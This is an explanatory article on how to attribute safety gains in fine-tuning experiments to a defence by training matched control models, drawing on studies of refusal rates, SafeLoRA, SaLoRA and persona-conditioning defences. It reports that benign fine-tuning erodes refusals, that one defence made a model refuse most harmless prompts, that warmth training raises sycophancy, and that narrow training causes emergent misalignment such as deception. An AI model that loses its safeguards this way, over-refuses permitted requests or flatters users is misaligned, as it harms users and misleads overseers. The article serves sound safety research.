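# Attribution controls in fine-tuning experiments: separating a defence's effect from the effect of fine-tuning

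## Why comparing a model before and after training cannot credit the defence

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model in stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on sample conversations and human preferences produces an instruct model, which follows instructions and declines requests that its developer considers dangerous. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers, which changes the weights again.

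In the usual supervised form, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to raise the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the dataset, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. One pass through the data is an epoch. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Many experimenters prefer a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ it is applied to and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it:

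$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$, the rank, is the small inner dimension of the two matrices, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales their effect. The added matrices form an adapter. Such methods typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

Many defences combine a protective ingredient with a good deal of ordinary training. The simplest fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on safety training, describes more elaborate ones. TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data for several steps, then updates the weights so that the attacked copy still behaves safely. Booster adds a term to the training loss that shrinks the gain an attacker would get from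 one step of harmful fine-tuning. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later malicious training also damages its general abilities.

Experimenters usually score the result by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and measuring the refusal rate, the share it declines. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and defines the attack success rate in this setting as one minus the refusal rate. Keyword matching takes little compute but is crude, because an answer without an apology counts as a success for the attacker even if it is useless. The alternative is a judge, a second model that reads each answer. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, comes with a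 judge trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers to decide whether a model fulfilled the request. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, decides whether the answer is unsafe. The two judgements can differ because a model can respond to an unsafe request with harmless advice.

Scoring a model before and after training it with a defence does not isolate the defence's effect, because training without any defensive purpose can also change the score.

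### Harmless training that raises harmful compliance

Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the test with better controls for chance. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions, each cut to 14,624 examples. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose substantially in all four combinations, and further epochs either raised it more or left it at the higher level.

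The effect also occurs in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B on Dolly for one epoch with LoRA and found substantially higher harmfulness scores in all three, without any jailbreak prompt. A small amount of data can cause it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), one model had an attack success rate of 83.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety lowered the rate to 54.2%, and it stayed above 52% in every condition tested.

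The size of the shift depends heavily on the model, and also on the adapter strength and the training language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight languages and trained six instruct models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version, with three seeds per setting and 357 models evaluated in total, counting variants. One epoch on the English data raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests from 30.2% to 65.5%, but Llama-3.2-1B's only from 34.5% to 38.4%. With the adapter strength $\alpha/r$ at 2 instead of 8, Gemma's compliance rose only to 44.1%. Training on the Hindi translation of the same examples raised Gemma's compliance on the English test to 76.8%.

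Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, showed that two harmless datasets can differ just as sharply in their effect on safety. They collected harmless requests that the starting model tended to refuse and paired them with ordinary helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of the examples. After training on them, a judge rated the models' answers to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The averages were 2.56 for Llama-3.2-3B, 2.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.08 for Qwen3-4B. Training on ordinary Alpaca examples gave 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00 on the same models. An experimenter who used only the Alpaca data would have concluded that harmless fine-tuning is safe for these models.

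### Harmless training that lowers the score

Fine-tuning alone has increased refusal in enough cases that a before-and-after comparison is not a reliably cautious estimate of a defence's effect. It would be if every fine-tuning run eroded refusal, because a defence would then have to overcome the erosion before it showed a gain.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four instruct models with LoRA on tasks whose answers a program can check: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes/no reading comprehension (BoolQ). They picked the most accurate checkpoint for each task, as a practitioner would, and ran Llama Guard on its answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The percentages of answers judged harmful were:

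| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Mathematics training cut the harmfulness of Qwen-3-4B by more than two thirds, a drop large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a defence. The same training made Llama-3.2-1B slightly more harmful. The ARC and BoolQ results are less reliable, because training on one-letter or one-word answers left some models incoherent on the safety questions, and Llama Guard scored many incoherent answers as unsafe. GSM8K and Science10k did not produce such large swings, and Qwen-3-4B became less harmful after training on either.

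Hawkins and colleagues saw a similar split. Training on the same English data more than doubled Gemma-3-1B's compliance but lowered Qwen3-0.6B's from 83.2% to 69.8%. In a smaller set of runs on larger models, Llama-3.1-8B again became more compliant and the Qwen models became less compliant. The fall may not be a trait of the Qwen family, because *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found a rise in Qwen2.5, an earlier generation trained on different data with different settings. Fraser and colleagues also recorded a fall, in GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably added its own safeguards, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training itself.

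Small changes to the training text can reverse the direction of a before-and-after change. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly twice, once as published and once with a quarter of the words in each instruction shuffled. On ToxiGen, which prompts models to produce hate speech, the model gave toxic output 85.4% of the time before fine-tuning. Normal Dolly raised this to 87.4%, and shuffled Dolly lowered it to 84.0%. This is weak evidence here because the differences are small, the measure is toxicity rather than refusal, and the base model had no trained refusals to lose. On a second dataset, GPT4-Alpaca, toxicity rose to between 90% and 91% with or without shuffling. Still, shuffling words is not a plausible defence, and a before-and-after comparison on Dolly alone would have credited it with reducing toxicity by 1.4 points.

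Plain fine-tuning can change an individual model's behaviour even when its average effect is close to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. It compared 104 adapters trained on innocuous answers with adapters trained on misaligned answers to the same prompts. The innocuous adapters shifted the misalignment score by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for the others. But one innocuous adapter, a Ministral-3-14B model trained on secure code, reached 0.275, while no other innocuous adapter exceeded 0.090.

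### Why the score moves

One proposed reason is a general shift towards compliance. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found one direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and another that separates complying from refusing answers. After harmless fine-tuning, the activations still separated the two kinds of prompt, but those for harmful prompts had moved markedly towards compliance. On this account, training on thousands of answered requests makes the model more likely to answer any request, including those it still represents as harmful. Wang and colleagues' result fits this explanation, as the training has the strongest effect where the model would otherwise have refused.

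This explains the rises but not the falls. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that model families differ in how they respond to a small disturbance of their internal representations. In their data, small shifts went with more compliance in the Llama models and more refusal in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. That is a correlation across a few models, and no one can yet use it to predict the direction of the change in a new one.

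Changes in the form of the answers also affect harmful compliance. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had Llama-3.2-1B write the answers, then trained the model on them. With the procedure otherwise unchanged, harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it fell. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training the model on answers that differ from its own in content or style. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reached a compatible view after a comparison adapter that was meant to be neutral weakened the model's resistance to attack. The experimenters had trained this adapter on text similar in register to that of their defence. They checked whether it had simply learned the opposite of refusal, but found almost no overlap with the refusal direction inside the model. They concluded that the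 register of the synthetic text was the likelier cause.

A model can also score as safer after training because it has lost the ability to write a usable answer. Qwen3-0.6B, the model whose harmful compliance fell in the multilingual experiments, also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, which Hawkins and colleagues read as a sign of collapse. When they extended training to five epochs, harmful compliance frequently dropped to zero across the models, apparently for the same reason.

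### A second trained model as the comparison

The direction and size of the shift vary with the model, the data, the adapter settings and the judge, so experimenters have no standard correction to subtract. They have to measure the shift in the same experiment by training a second model, the control model, from the same starting model and in the same way, leaving out only the component that is meant to defend. ("Control" here means a condition for comparison, not keeping an AI system under control.) They can credit the defence only with the difference between the defended model and the control model.

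A control can show that a defence caused harm as well as benefit. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts and cut jailbreak success from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from about a fifth to between 74% and 84%. In the control for the effect of LoRA training in general, these refusals rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 60 in the defended model, so most of the increase came from the defence data.

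*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) applied the same logic to four selected cases in which a defence against one risk had worsened another. Its controls received a comparable amount of ordinary training on GSM8K. In two cases, the other risk rose by 35.2% and 19.6% with the defence but fell by 5.8% and 12.5% in the controls. In the remaining two, it rose by 35.7% and 56.3% with the defence and by 10.1% and 19.9% in the controls. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore have understated the harm done by the first two defences and overstated the harm done by the other two.

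Comparing with the starting model can even reverse which model a defence appears to help more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which takes a finished LoRA adapter and projects some of its weight changes onto directions associated with safety training. After GSM8K training with SafeLoRA, harmfulness was 20.07 percentage points below its starting value on Qwen-3-4B and 1.93 points below on Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the defence look about ten times as effective on Qwen. But plain LoRA on the same task, with checkpoints again chosen for accuracy, lowered Qwen's harmfulness from 27.01% to 8.46% and raised Llama's from 5.11% to 6.93%. Compared with plain LoRA, SafeLoRA lowered harmfulness by 1.52 points on Qwen and 3.75 on Llama.

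The survey by Li and colleagues gives another example. They tested SaLoRA, a different method despite the similar name, which confines the adapter's updates to directions that should not disturb safe behaviour. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples and counted refusals on 100 harmful queries. The model refused 82% of the queries before training and 99% after training with SaLoRA, a gain of 17 points. Ordinary LoRA training on the same data raised refusals to 95%, so 13 of the 17 points appeared without any defence. The other four points represent four answers, a smaller difference than the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found, on another benchmark, between runs of one recipe with different seeds. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused every query before training and 99% after training with either SaLoRA or ordinary LoRA.

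## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

Experimenters have to decide what they are claiming before they choose a comparison. SaLoRA's 17-point gain over the starting model and its four-point gain over ordinary LoRA are both correct. The 17-point gain is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to replace the current model with the SaLoRA version, but a researcher who wants to know whether SaLoRA's restriction on the adapter is worth adopting needs the four-point gain.

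Three comparisons cover most claims about defences. In the table below, the tested component is the part of the training that the claim is about, such as a set of examples, a loss term or a prompt format.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Defended model against starting model | Is the model safer than before this training? |
| Defended model against control model | Did the tested component make it safer? |
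| Full method against the method with one part removed | What does that part contribute? |

A decision about release may need only the comparison with the starting model, as long as users would otherwise be using that model. It makes no difference to them whether the finished model's refusals come from the defence or from the ordinary training around it. If the developer has already decided to fine-tune, for instance to teach a customer-service style, the useful comparison is with a model given the same fine-tuning without the defence.

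The control becomes necessary once someone claims that the defence caused the improvement. Other developers will apply the defence to their own models and data, without the rest of the original training. An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, matters mostly to those who maintain or adopt the method, because each part requires compute or data, or makes the model less useful.

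The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for drug regulators. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) asks trial planners to define an "estimand" before they design a trial. An estimand is a precise description of the effect they want to estimate, including the alternative treatment. It also asks them to decide how to handle events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means, such as a patient taking a second drug. In fine-tuning, the obvious example is a run that leaves the model incoherent. The experimenter should decide in advance whether the resulting fall in harmful answers counts in the defence's favour. Counting every run measures the effect of adopting the recipe, including its failures. Dropping the incoherent models measures the effect only among runs that stay coherent, and it biases the result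 if models become incoherent more often in one condition than in the other.

### What the control model stands in for

The usual framework for such comparisons, potential outcomes, goes back to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave it a compact form. Take a unit $u$, a treatment $t$ and an alternative $c$. The unit has two potential outcomes, $Y_t(u)$ under the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ under the alternative, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is

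$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

No one can observe the outcome $Y$ for the same unit under both the treatment $t$ and the control $c$. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a pupil who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. For a defence, the unit is a single training run from a given checkpoint, $t$ is training with the tested component, $c$ is matched training without it, and $Y$ is a score such as the refusal rate. Once a run has included the defence, its score without the defence cannot be observed, so the control model's score serves as a substitute.

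How good a substitute it is depends on assumptions. Holland describes one option, which is to treat two units as interchangeable, as laboratory scientists do with carefully prepared samples. This is more plausible for language models than for pupils, because anyone with the weights can copy a checkpoint exactly. But the copies diverge once they train on different data, and giving both runs the same seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) doesn't ensure that those choices have the same effects. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point spread between runs of one recipe, which shows how far apart identical copies can end up.

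The other route is to give up on the single run and estimate an average effect, $T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, from several runs in each arm. This needs independence: which runs receive the defence must have nothing to do with how they would have scored anyway. Holland shows what happens otherwise. If the treatment has the same effect on every unit, the observed difference between the arms is

$$T + \big[E(Y_c \mid \text{defended arm}) - E(Y_c \mid \text{control arm})\big]$$

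The bracketed term is the gap that would exist between the two groups of runs even if neither had the defence. An experimenter can expect this gap to be zero on average if they assign seeds at random, but not if they train five defended models and compare only the best one with a single control. If the chosen run's attack success rate would have been four points lower than the control's even without the defence, the experimenter will wrongly attribute those four points to the defence.

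A before-and-after comparison fits the same framework, with "no training" as the alternative. It is a sound way to estimate the effect of the whole training run, because frozen weights do not change on their own. Patients do, so ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) gives the main purpose of a control group as separating a treatment's effects from those of other factors, such as the natural course of the disease and patients' expectations. A defended model has no natural course, but the defence's effect still has to be separated from that of the rest of the training. The closest medical design is the add-on trial, in which both groups receive a standard therapy and one also receives the new drug while the other receives a placebo.

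Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide an example. They wanted to know whether training a model to be warm and empathetic must make it easier to jailbreak, and suspected that conversations with blunt, sceptical users (those low in what psychologists call agreeableness) would do less damage. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,431 such conversations, and it gave harmful answers to 36.00% of test prompts. That rate is 4.00 percentage points lower than the starting model's, 19.33 points lower than when the same model was trained on ESConv, a set of emotional-support conversations, and 39.00 points lower than when it was trained on EmpatheticDialogues, another empathy dataset. The apparent benefit varies almost tenfold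 depending on the comparison, even though the defended model is the same.

### Splitting the total change

Write $s_0$ for the starting model's score, $s_C$ for the control model's and $s_D$ for the defended model's. Then

$$\underbrace{s_D - s_0}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{(s_C - s_0)}_{\text{training-alone effect}} + \underbrace{(s_D - s_C)}_{\text{defence-specific effect}}$$

Cheung and Yang's second experiment has the three scores this needs. They took conversations with ChatGPT from a public collection, ShareGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite them. In the full method, GPT-4o made the user's turns less agreeable and the assistant's answers warm and de-escalating. The comparison arm, generic warmth training, kept the user's turns and only made the answers warmer. Four models then went through LoRA training with shared settings. The test was 300 harmful prompts in ten categories, scored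 by keyword matching. The scores are percentages and the changes are percentage points:

| Model | Starting model | Generic warmth | Full method | Total change | Training-alone effect | Defence-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.67 | 56.33 | 27.67 | −68.00 | −39.34 | −28.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.67 | 36.00 | 26.67 | −34.00 | −24.67 | −9.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.33 | 49.00 | 41.33 | +1.00 | +8.67 | −7.67 |
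| SmolLM3-3B | 38.00 | 51.67 | 42.33 | +4.33 | +13.67 | −9.34 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the 68-point drop also occurred in the comparison arm. This model initially complied with nearly everything, which Cheung and Yang attribute to minimal safety training, so almost any training on a cautious assistant's answers might have helped.

The full method made SmolLM3-3B 4.33 points easier to jailbreak than the starting model, but 9.34 points harder to jailbreak than the version given generic warmth training. A developer who needs a warm SmolLM3 therefore has some reason to prefer the full method to the generic recipe, but one who doesn't need warmth has no safety reason to do this training.

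The opposite reversal occurred on the experiment's other measure, a set of 265 red-teaming prompts, many of which use indirect attacks. Qwen's rate of harmful responses was 78.49% at the start, 32.08% after generic warmth training and 37.74% after the full method. A before-and-after comparison would credit the full method with a reduction of 40.75 points, but generic warmth training reduced the rate by 46.41 points, which is 5.66 more. Cheung and Yang write that the full method improves both measures on all four models. The claim is false under either comparison, because jailbreaks rose on two models relative to the starting point, and Qwen's red-teaming score was worse than after generic warmth training.

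Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. After Cheung and Yang's correction for testing four models, only Llama's jailbreak improvement over generic warmth is statistically significant. SmolLM3's improvement has a p-value of 0.022, above the corrected threshold of 0.0125. These tests account for the limited number of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

The starting scores are also unstable. Qwen's jailbreak rate before any training is 40.33% in this experiment and 51.00% in a later one in the same paper, although both use the same benchmark and a procedure that removes randomness from the model's answers. With a starting score of 51.00%, Qwen's total change would be −9.67 instead of +1.00, and its training-alone effect would be −2.00 instead of +8.67. The defence-specific effect would still be −7.67, because it is calculated without the starting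 score.

An error in the control's score, $s_C$, raises one of the two components by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the total stays correct. The components would add up to the total even if $s_C$ were the score of an unrelated model, and their doing so is therefore no evidence that the control is a good one.

### Why the sum does not separate two independent causes

Holland traces this kind of subtraction to John Stuart Mill's "method of residues" of 1843, which removes the part of a phenomenon already known to come from certain causes and attributes the rest to the remaining causes. In modern notation, if $a$ is the ordinary training and $b$ the defence, the residue is $Y_{ab} - Y_a$, the effect of adding $b$ when $a$ is already present. This can differ from the effect of $b$ alone, $Y_b - Y_0$, where $Y_0$ is the outcome with neither.

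Testing whether the two are equal takes four conditions rather than three. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, ran such a test with the anaesthetic lidocaine. They gave volunteers four painful injections in the jaw muscle, with or without lidocaine, and told them either that the injection contained a painkiller or that it did not. Forty-six people completed the experiment, which measured pain as the area under each person's curve of pain ratings over time. Belief in a painkiller reduced this area by 1,626 mm² on average, and lidocaine given without the person's knowledge reduced it by about 4,650. The sum of these effects is 6,279, but lidocaine given openly reduced the area by only 5,455. An ordinary placebo-controlled trial would subtract 1,626 from 5,455 and put the drug's effect at about 3,830, well below its effect when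 given in secret. The evidence for this discrepancy is borderline (p = 0.049), and part of it may be a ceiling effect, since pain cannot fall below zero.

An attack success rate cannot fall below zero. If ordinary training has already cut a model's rate to 5%, a defence can remove at most five more points, even if it would have removed forty from the starting model. Some defences have no effect without fine-tuning. SafeLoRA, for example, only modifies a finished adapter, so its entire effect depends on the training that produced the adapter.

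The defence-specific effect is therefore best reported as the effect of adding the component to a stated kind of training. Percentage shares are harder to interpret. When ordinary training is measured first, it accounts for 58% of Llama's improvement and the defence for 42%, but measuring the defence first might give a different split. On SmolLM3, the same calculation assigns 316% of the change to training and −216% to the defence.

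The size of the effect may also depend on the model. Holland suggests checking whether an effect is constant by dividing the units into groups and comparing the estimates. In the jailbreak table, the estimates for the four models range from −7.67 to −28.66 points, and the largest effect is in the model with the least prior safety training. Their average, about −14 points, would not describe any of the models well.

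### Controls and ablations

Cheung and Yang also trained each model on the rewritten user turns paired with the original, unmodified answers. Comparing this user-only version with the full method shows what rewriting the answers contributes, since nothing else differs. They measured warmth by how much more probable a small language model, GPT-2, found the answer after an opening such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". The warmth figures are changes from the starting model:

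| Model | Jailbreaks, user-only (%) | Jailbreaks, full method (%) | Warmth, user-only | Warmth, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.33 | 27.67 | +0.004 | +0.017 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.33 | 26.67 | −0.004 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.67 | 41.33 | −0.008 | +0.022 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.00 | 42.33 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

The simpler version was harder to jailbreak on every model except Mistral. On Llama and Qwen, the rewritten answers added warmth but reduced jailbreak resistance by between five and six points. On SmolLM3, they reduced it by 24 points and added no warmth. Cheung and Yang describe the rewritten answers as restoring warmth while preserving the safety gains, which fits the results for Mistral but not for SmolLM3. An ablation scored only on jailbreaks would have made the answer rewriting look like a mistake, because it would not have measured the warmth that the rewriting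 was meant to add.

An ablation is not a substitute for a control. The user-only model still includes part of the method that is meant to protect, so subtracting its score from the full method's does not give the effect of the whole method. On SmolLM3 that subtraction gives +24.33, which is the effect of rewriting the answers once the user turns have changed. The user-only model would therefore be the right control for a claim about answer rewriting alone, but it is an ablation for a claim about the whole method.

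Ablations can also mislead when two parts of a defence do the same job. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests after ordinary training, and with 10% after training with either or both of two protective parts. Removing either part alone from the full method leaves the rate at 10%, so each part looks useless. The 30-point effect shows up only when the full method is compared with a control that has neither part.

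Comparing a combined defence with one of its parts can also show that the combination is worse than that part alone. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested defences for image classifiers against inputs that an attacker has subtly altered. Many papers had claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on such inputs. Under stronger attacks, many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

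### Is generic warmth training a neutral comparison?

A control should show what ordinary training does, and generic warmth training is not quite ordinary. The recipe comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) and was designed to change behaviour, with instructions for GPT-4o to add reassurance and validate the user's feelings. Across five models, this training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Trial designers would call a warmth-trained model an active control, because it receives a different treatment rather than a placebo.

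It is less clear whether warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the originals. But they trained for two epochs at one-twentieth of Cheung and Yang's learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In Cheung and Yang's results, generic warmth training on ShareGPT raised SmolLM3's jailbreak rate from 38.00% to 51.67%, while the same kind of training on mental-health conversations lowered it from 39.33% to 25.00%.

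The uncertainty matters because any harm done by the comparison arm reappears as a benefit of the defence. Let $s_N$ be the score after neutral training on the same conversations without rewriting. Then

$$s_D - s_C = (s_D - s_N) - (s_C - s_N)$$

If generic warmth raised SmolLM3's jailbreak rate by 9.34 points relative to neutral training, the full method would be no more protective than neutral training. Cheung and Yang did not train a model on the unrewritten conversations, so the size of generic warmth's effect is unknown.

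The same gap weakens their claim that the method works because the disagreeable user turns protect the model. The user-only and generic warmth arms differ in both the user's turns and the answers, so either could account for the 33.67-point difference between them on SmolLM3. A model trained on the original conversations would differ from the user-only model only in the user's turns.

The generic warmth instructions to GPT-4o also lacked the full method's order to "refuse harmful requests when needed". Cheung and Yang state that the source data contains no harmful prompts or explicit refusals, in which case the order would have had little effect. But Ibrahim and colleagues, who sampled from the same corpus, found enough refusals to make them one of six categories and deliberately kept them. Counting the refusals in the two rewritten datasets would help to show whether the full method included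 safety training that the comparison did not.

The results do support the narrower claim that, for a developer who has decided on warmth training, Cheung and Yang's recipe appears safer against direct jailbreaks than the generic one. The mental-health experiment strengthens this claim, because both arms had 1,000 examples and the full method scored better on both safety measures in all four models.

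Ibrahim and colleagues had the reverse problem, because warmth was the component they were testing. They trained three of their models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the errors seen in the warm models. But a cold style is the opposite of warmth rather than its absence, and the two sets of answers may differ in other ways, as they acknowledge. Cold training slightly improved Llama-70b, so the gap between its warm and cold versions overstates how much worse the warm version is than the original.

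## Choosing what the control model is trained on

Cheung and Yang's warm answers and Ibrahim and colleagues' cold ones show how easily a control can become a treatment, so experimenters need to decide what the control's training data should share with the defended model's. Any feature found in only one of the datasets can explain a difference between the two models, even if it isn't part of the defence, whereas a shared feature cannot explain the difference by itself.

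Five designs are common, listed here from the loosest match to the tightest:

| Control's training data | Shared with the defended model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated harmless data | Amount of training | Any training of this length would do the same |
| Other examples from the same domain | Also subject and format | Any training on this subject would do the same |
| Same prompts, different answers | Also the prompts | The prompts cause the change |
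| Same data, shuffled labels | All the text, and how often each label occurs | Seeing the text and labels is enough, however they are paired |
| Same data and losses, one element changed | Everything but that element | Some other part of the recipe causes the change |

The order is approximate. For example, shuffled data contains all of the defence's text, but also mismatched pairs that nobody would otherwise train on.

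### Unrelated data

The loosest control is the starting model fine-tuned on an unrelated public dataset with the same update budget as the defended model (steps, batch size, learning rate and so on). Anyone who knows those settings can build it, even without the defence's data. If the control's score moves as far as the defended model's, the experimenter has no grounds for crediting the defence with the change.

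*One Risk Down, Another Up* uses controls of this kind, trained on GSM8K, for four cases where a defence against one risk had raised another. The table below adds the scores behind the percentage changes. NPO (negative preference optimisation), used here as a privacy defence, trains a model to assign lower probability to selected texts. Unbias and Task Vector are fairness defences. Misuse is the share of harmful instructions that the model does not refuse. The privacy score is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's judgements of privacy-sensitive situations and people's, so a higher score means less agreement with people.

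| Defence and model | Risk | Start | Defended | Control | Change, defended | Change, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama-3.2-1B | Misuse | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Unbias, Llama-3.2-1B | Privacy | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.38 | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Unbias, Llama-3.1-8B | Privacy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Task Vector, Gemma-2-2B | Misuse | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 | +56.3% | +19.9% |

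In all four cases the risk rose more with the defence than with mathematics training, so the length of training does not fully explain the increases. The amount it explains varies. Task Vector's increase in misuse falls from 0.11 to 0.07 when measured against the mathematics-trained control instead of the starting model, while NPO's rises from 0.13 to 0.15.

The two control figures for Unbias on Llama-3.2-1B, a score of 0.38 and a result 10.1% above the starting score, are inconsistent. The starting score is 0.321 before rounding, so 0.38 is about 18% above it. Mathematics training reproduced a little over a quarter of the rise if the percentage is right, or about half if the score is right.

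These were also selected cases. The researchers found 42 significant increases in other risks and 37 significant decreases among the 18 defended models they trained themselves, and they trained controls for four of the increases. This selection matters because effects varied between models. NPO's effect on misuse was +35.2% on Llama-3.2-1B but −12.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and −15.5% on Gemma-2-2B. When a case is picked for its large increase, part of that increase is probably due to chance, which would not carry over to a separately trained control. The published comparison also covers only side effects, so it does not show whether mathematics training would have lowered the risks that the defences were meant to lower.

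The larger limitation is that the defended models and their controls differ in both data and objective. GSM8K training raises the probability of worked solutions, whereas NPO lowers the probability of the text it is given. The 0.15 gap in misuse could come from the text, the unusual loss or both. The mismatch is even greater for Task Vector, which usually fine-tunes a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K adds its weight change to the model, so a closer control would subtract that change instead.

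The choice of unrelated dataset can also determine whether a defence appears to work. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6.9% of unsafe prompts after GSM8K training and to 3.6% after training on science questions. A defended version that gave harmful answers to 5% would look better than the mathematics control but worse than the science control. Training controls on two or three unrelated datasets and reporting the range would guard against this and require only the extra runs.

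### Other data from the same domain

A closer control uses different examples on the same subject and in the same format. If a defence trains the model on medical conversations with added safety advice, its control would be trained on other medical conversations of similar length without the advice. This addresses the objection that any medical fine-tuning would have changed the score.

The best-known example comes from research on emergent misalignment, where secure code is an obvious control for insecure code. This control shows whether training on code is enough to cause the misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes this pair in EMERGE, a benchmark with thirteen datasets known to cause misalignment and a harmless counterpart for each. Eight models were trained separately on every dataset, producing 104 misaligned adapters and 104 controls. The secure-code dataset matches the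 insecure one in domain and format but shares less than 5% of its prompts.

EMERGE measures eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training subject. If the starting model shows behaviour $b$ in a fraction $r_b$ of its answers and the fine-tuned model in a fraction $r'_b$, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every scored answer now shows the behaviour. The benchmark divides by $1 - r_b$, the largest possible increase, so that it can average shifts across behaviours that start from very different rates.

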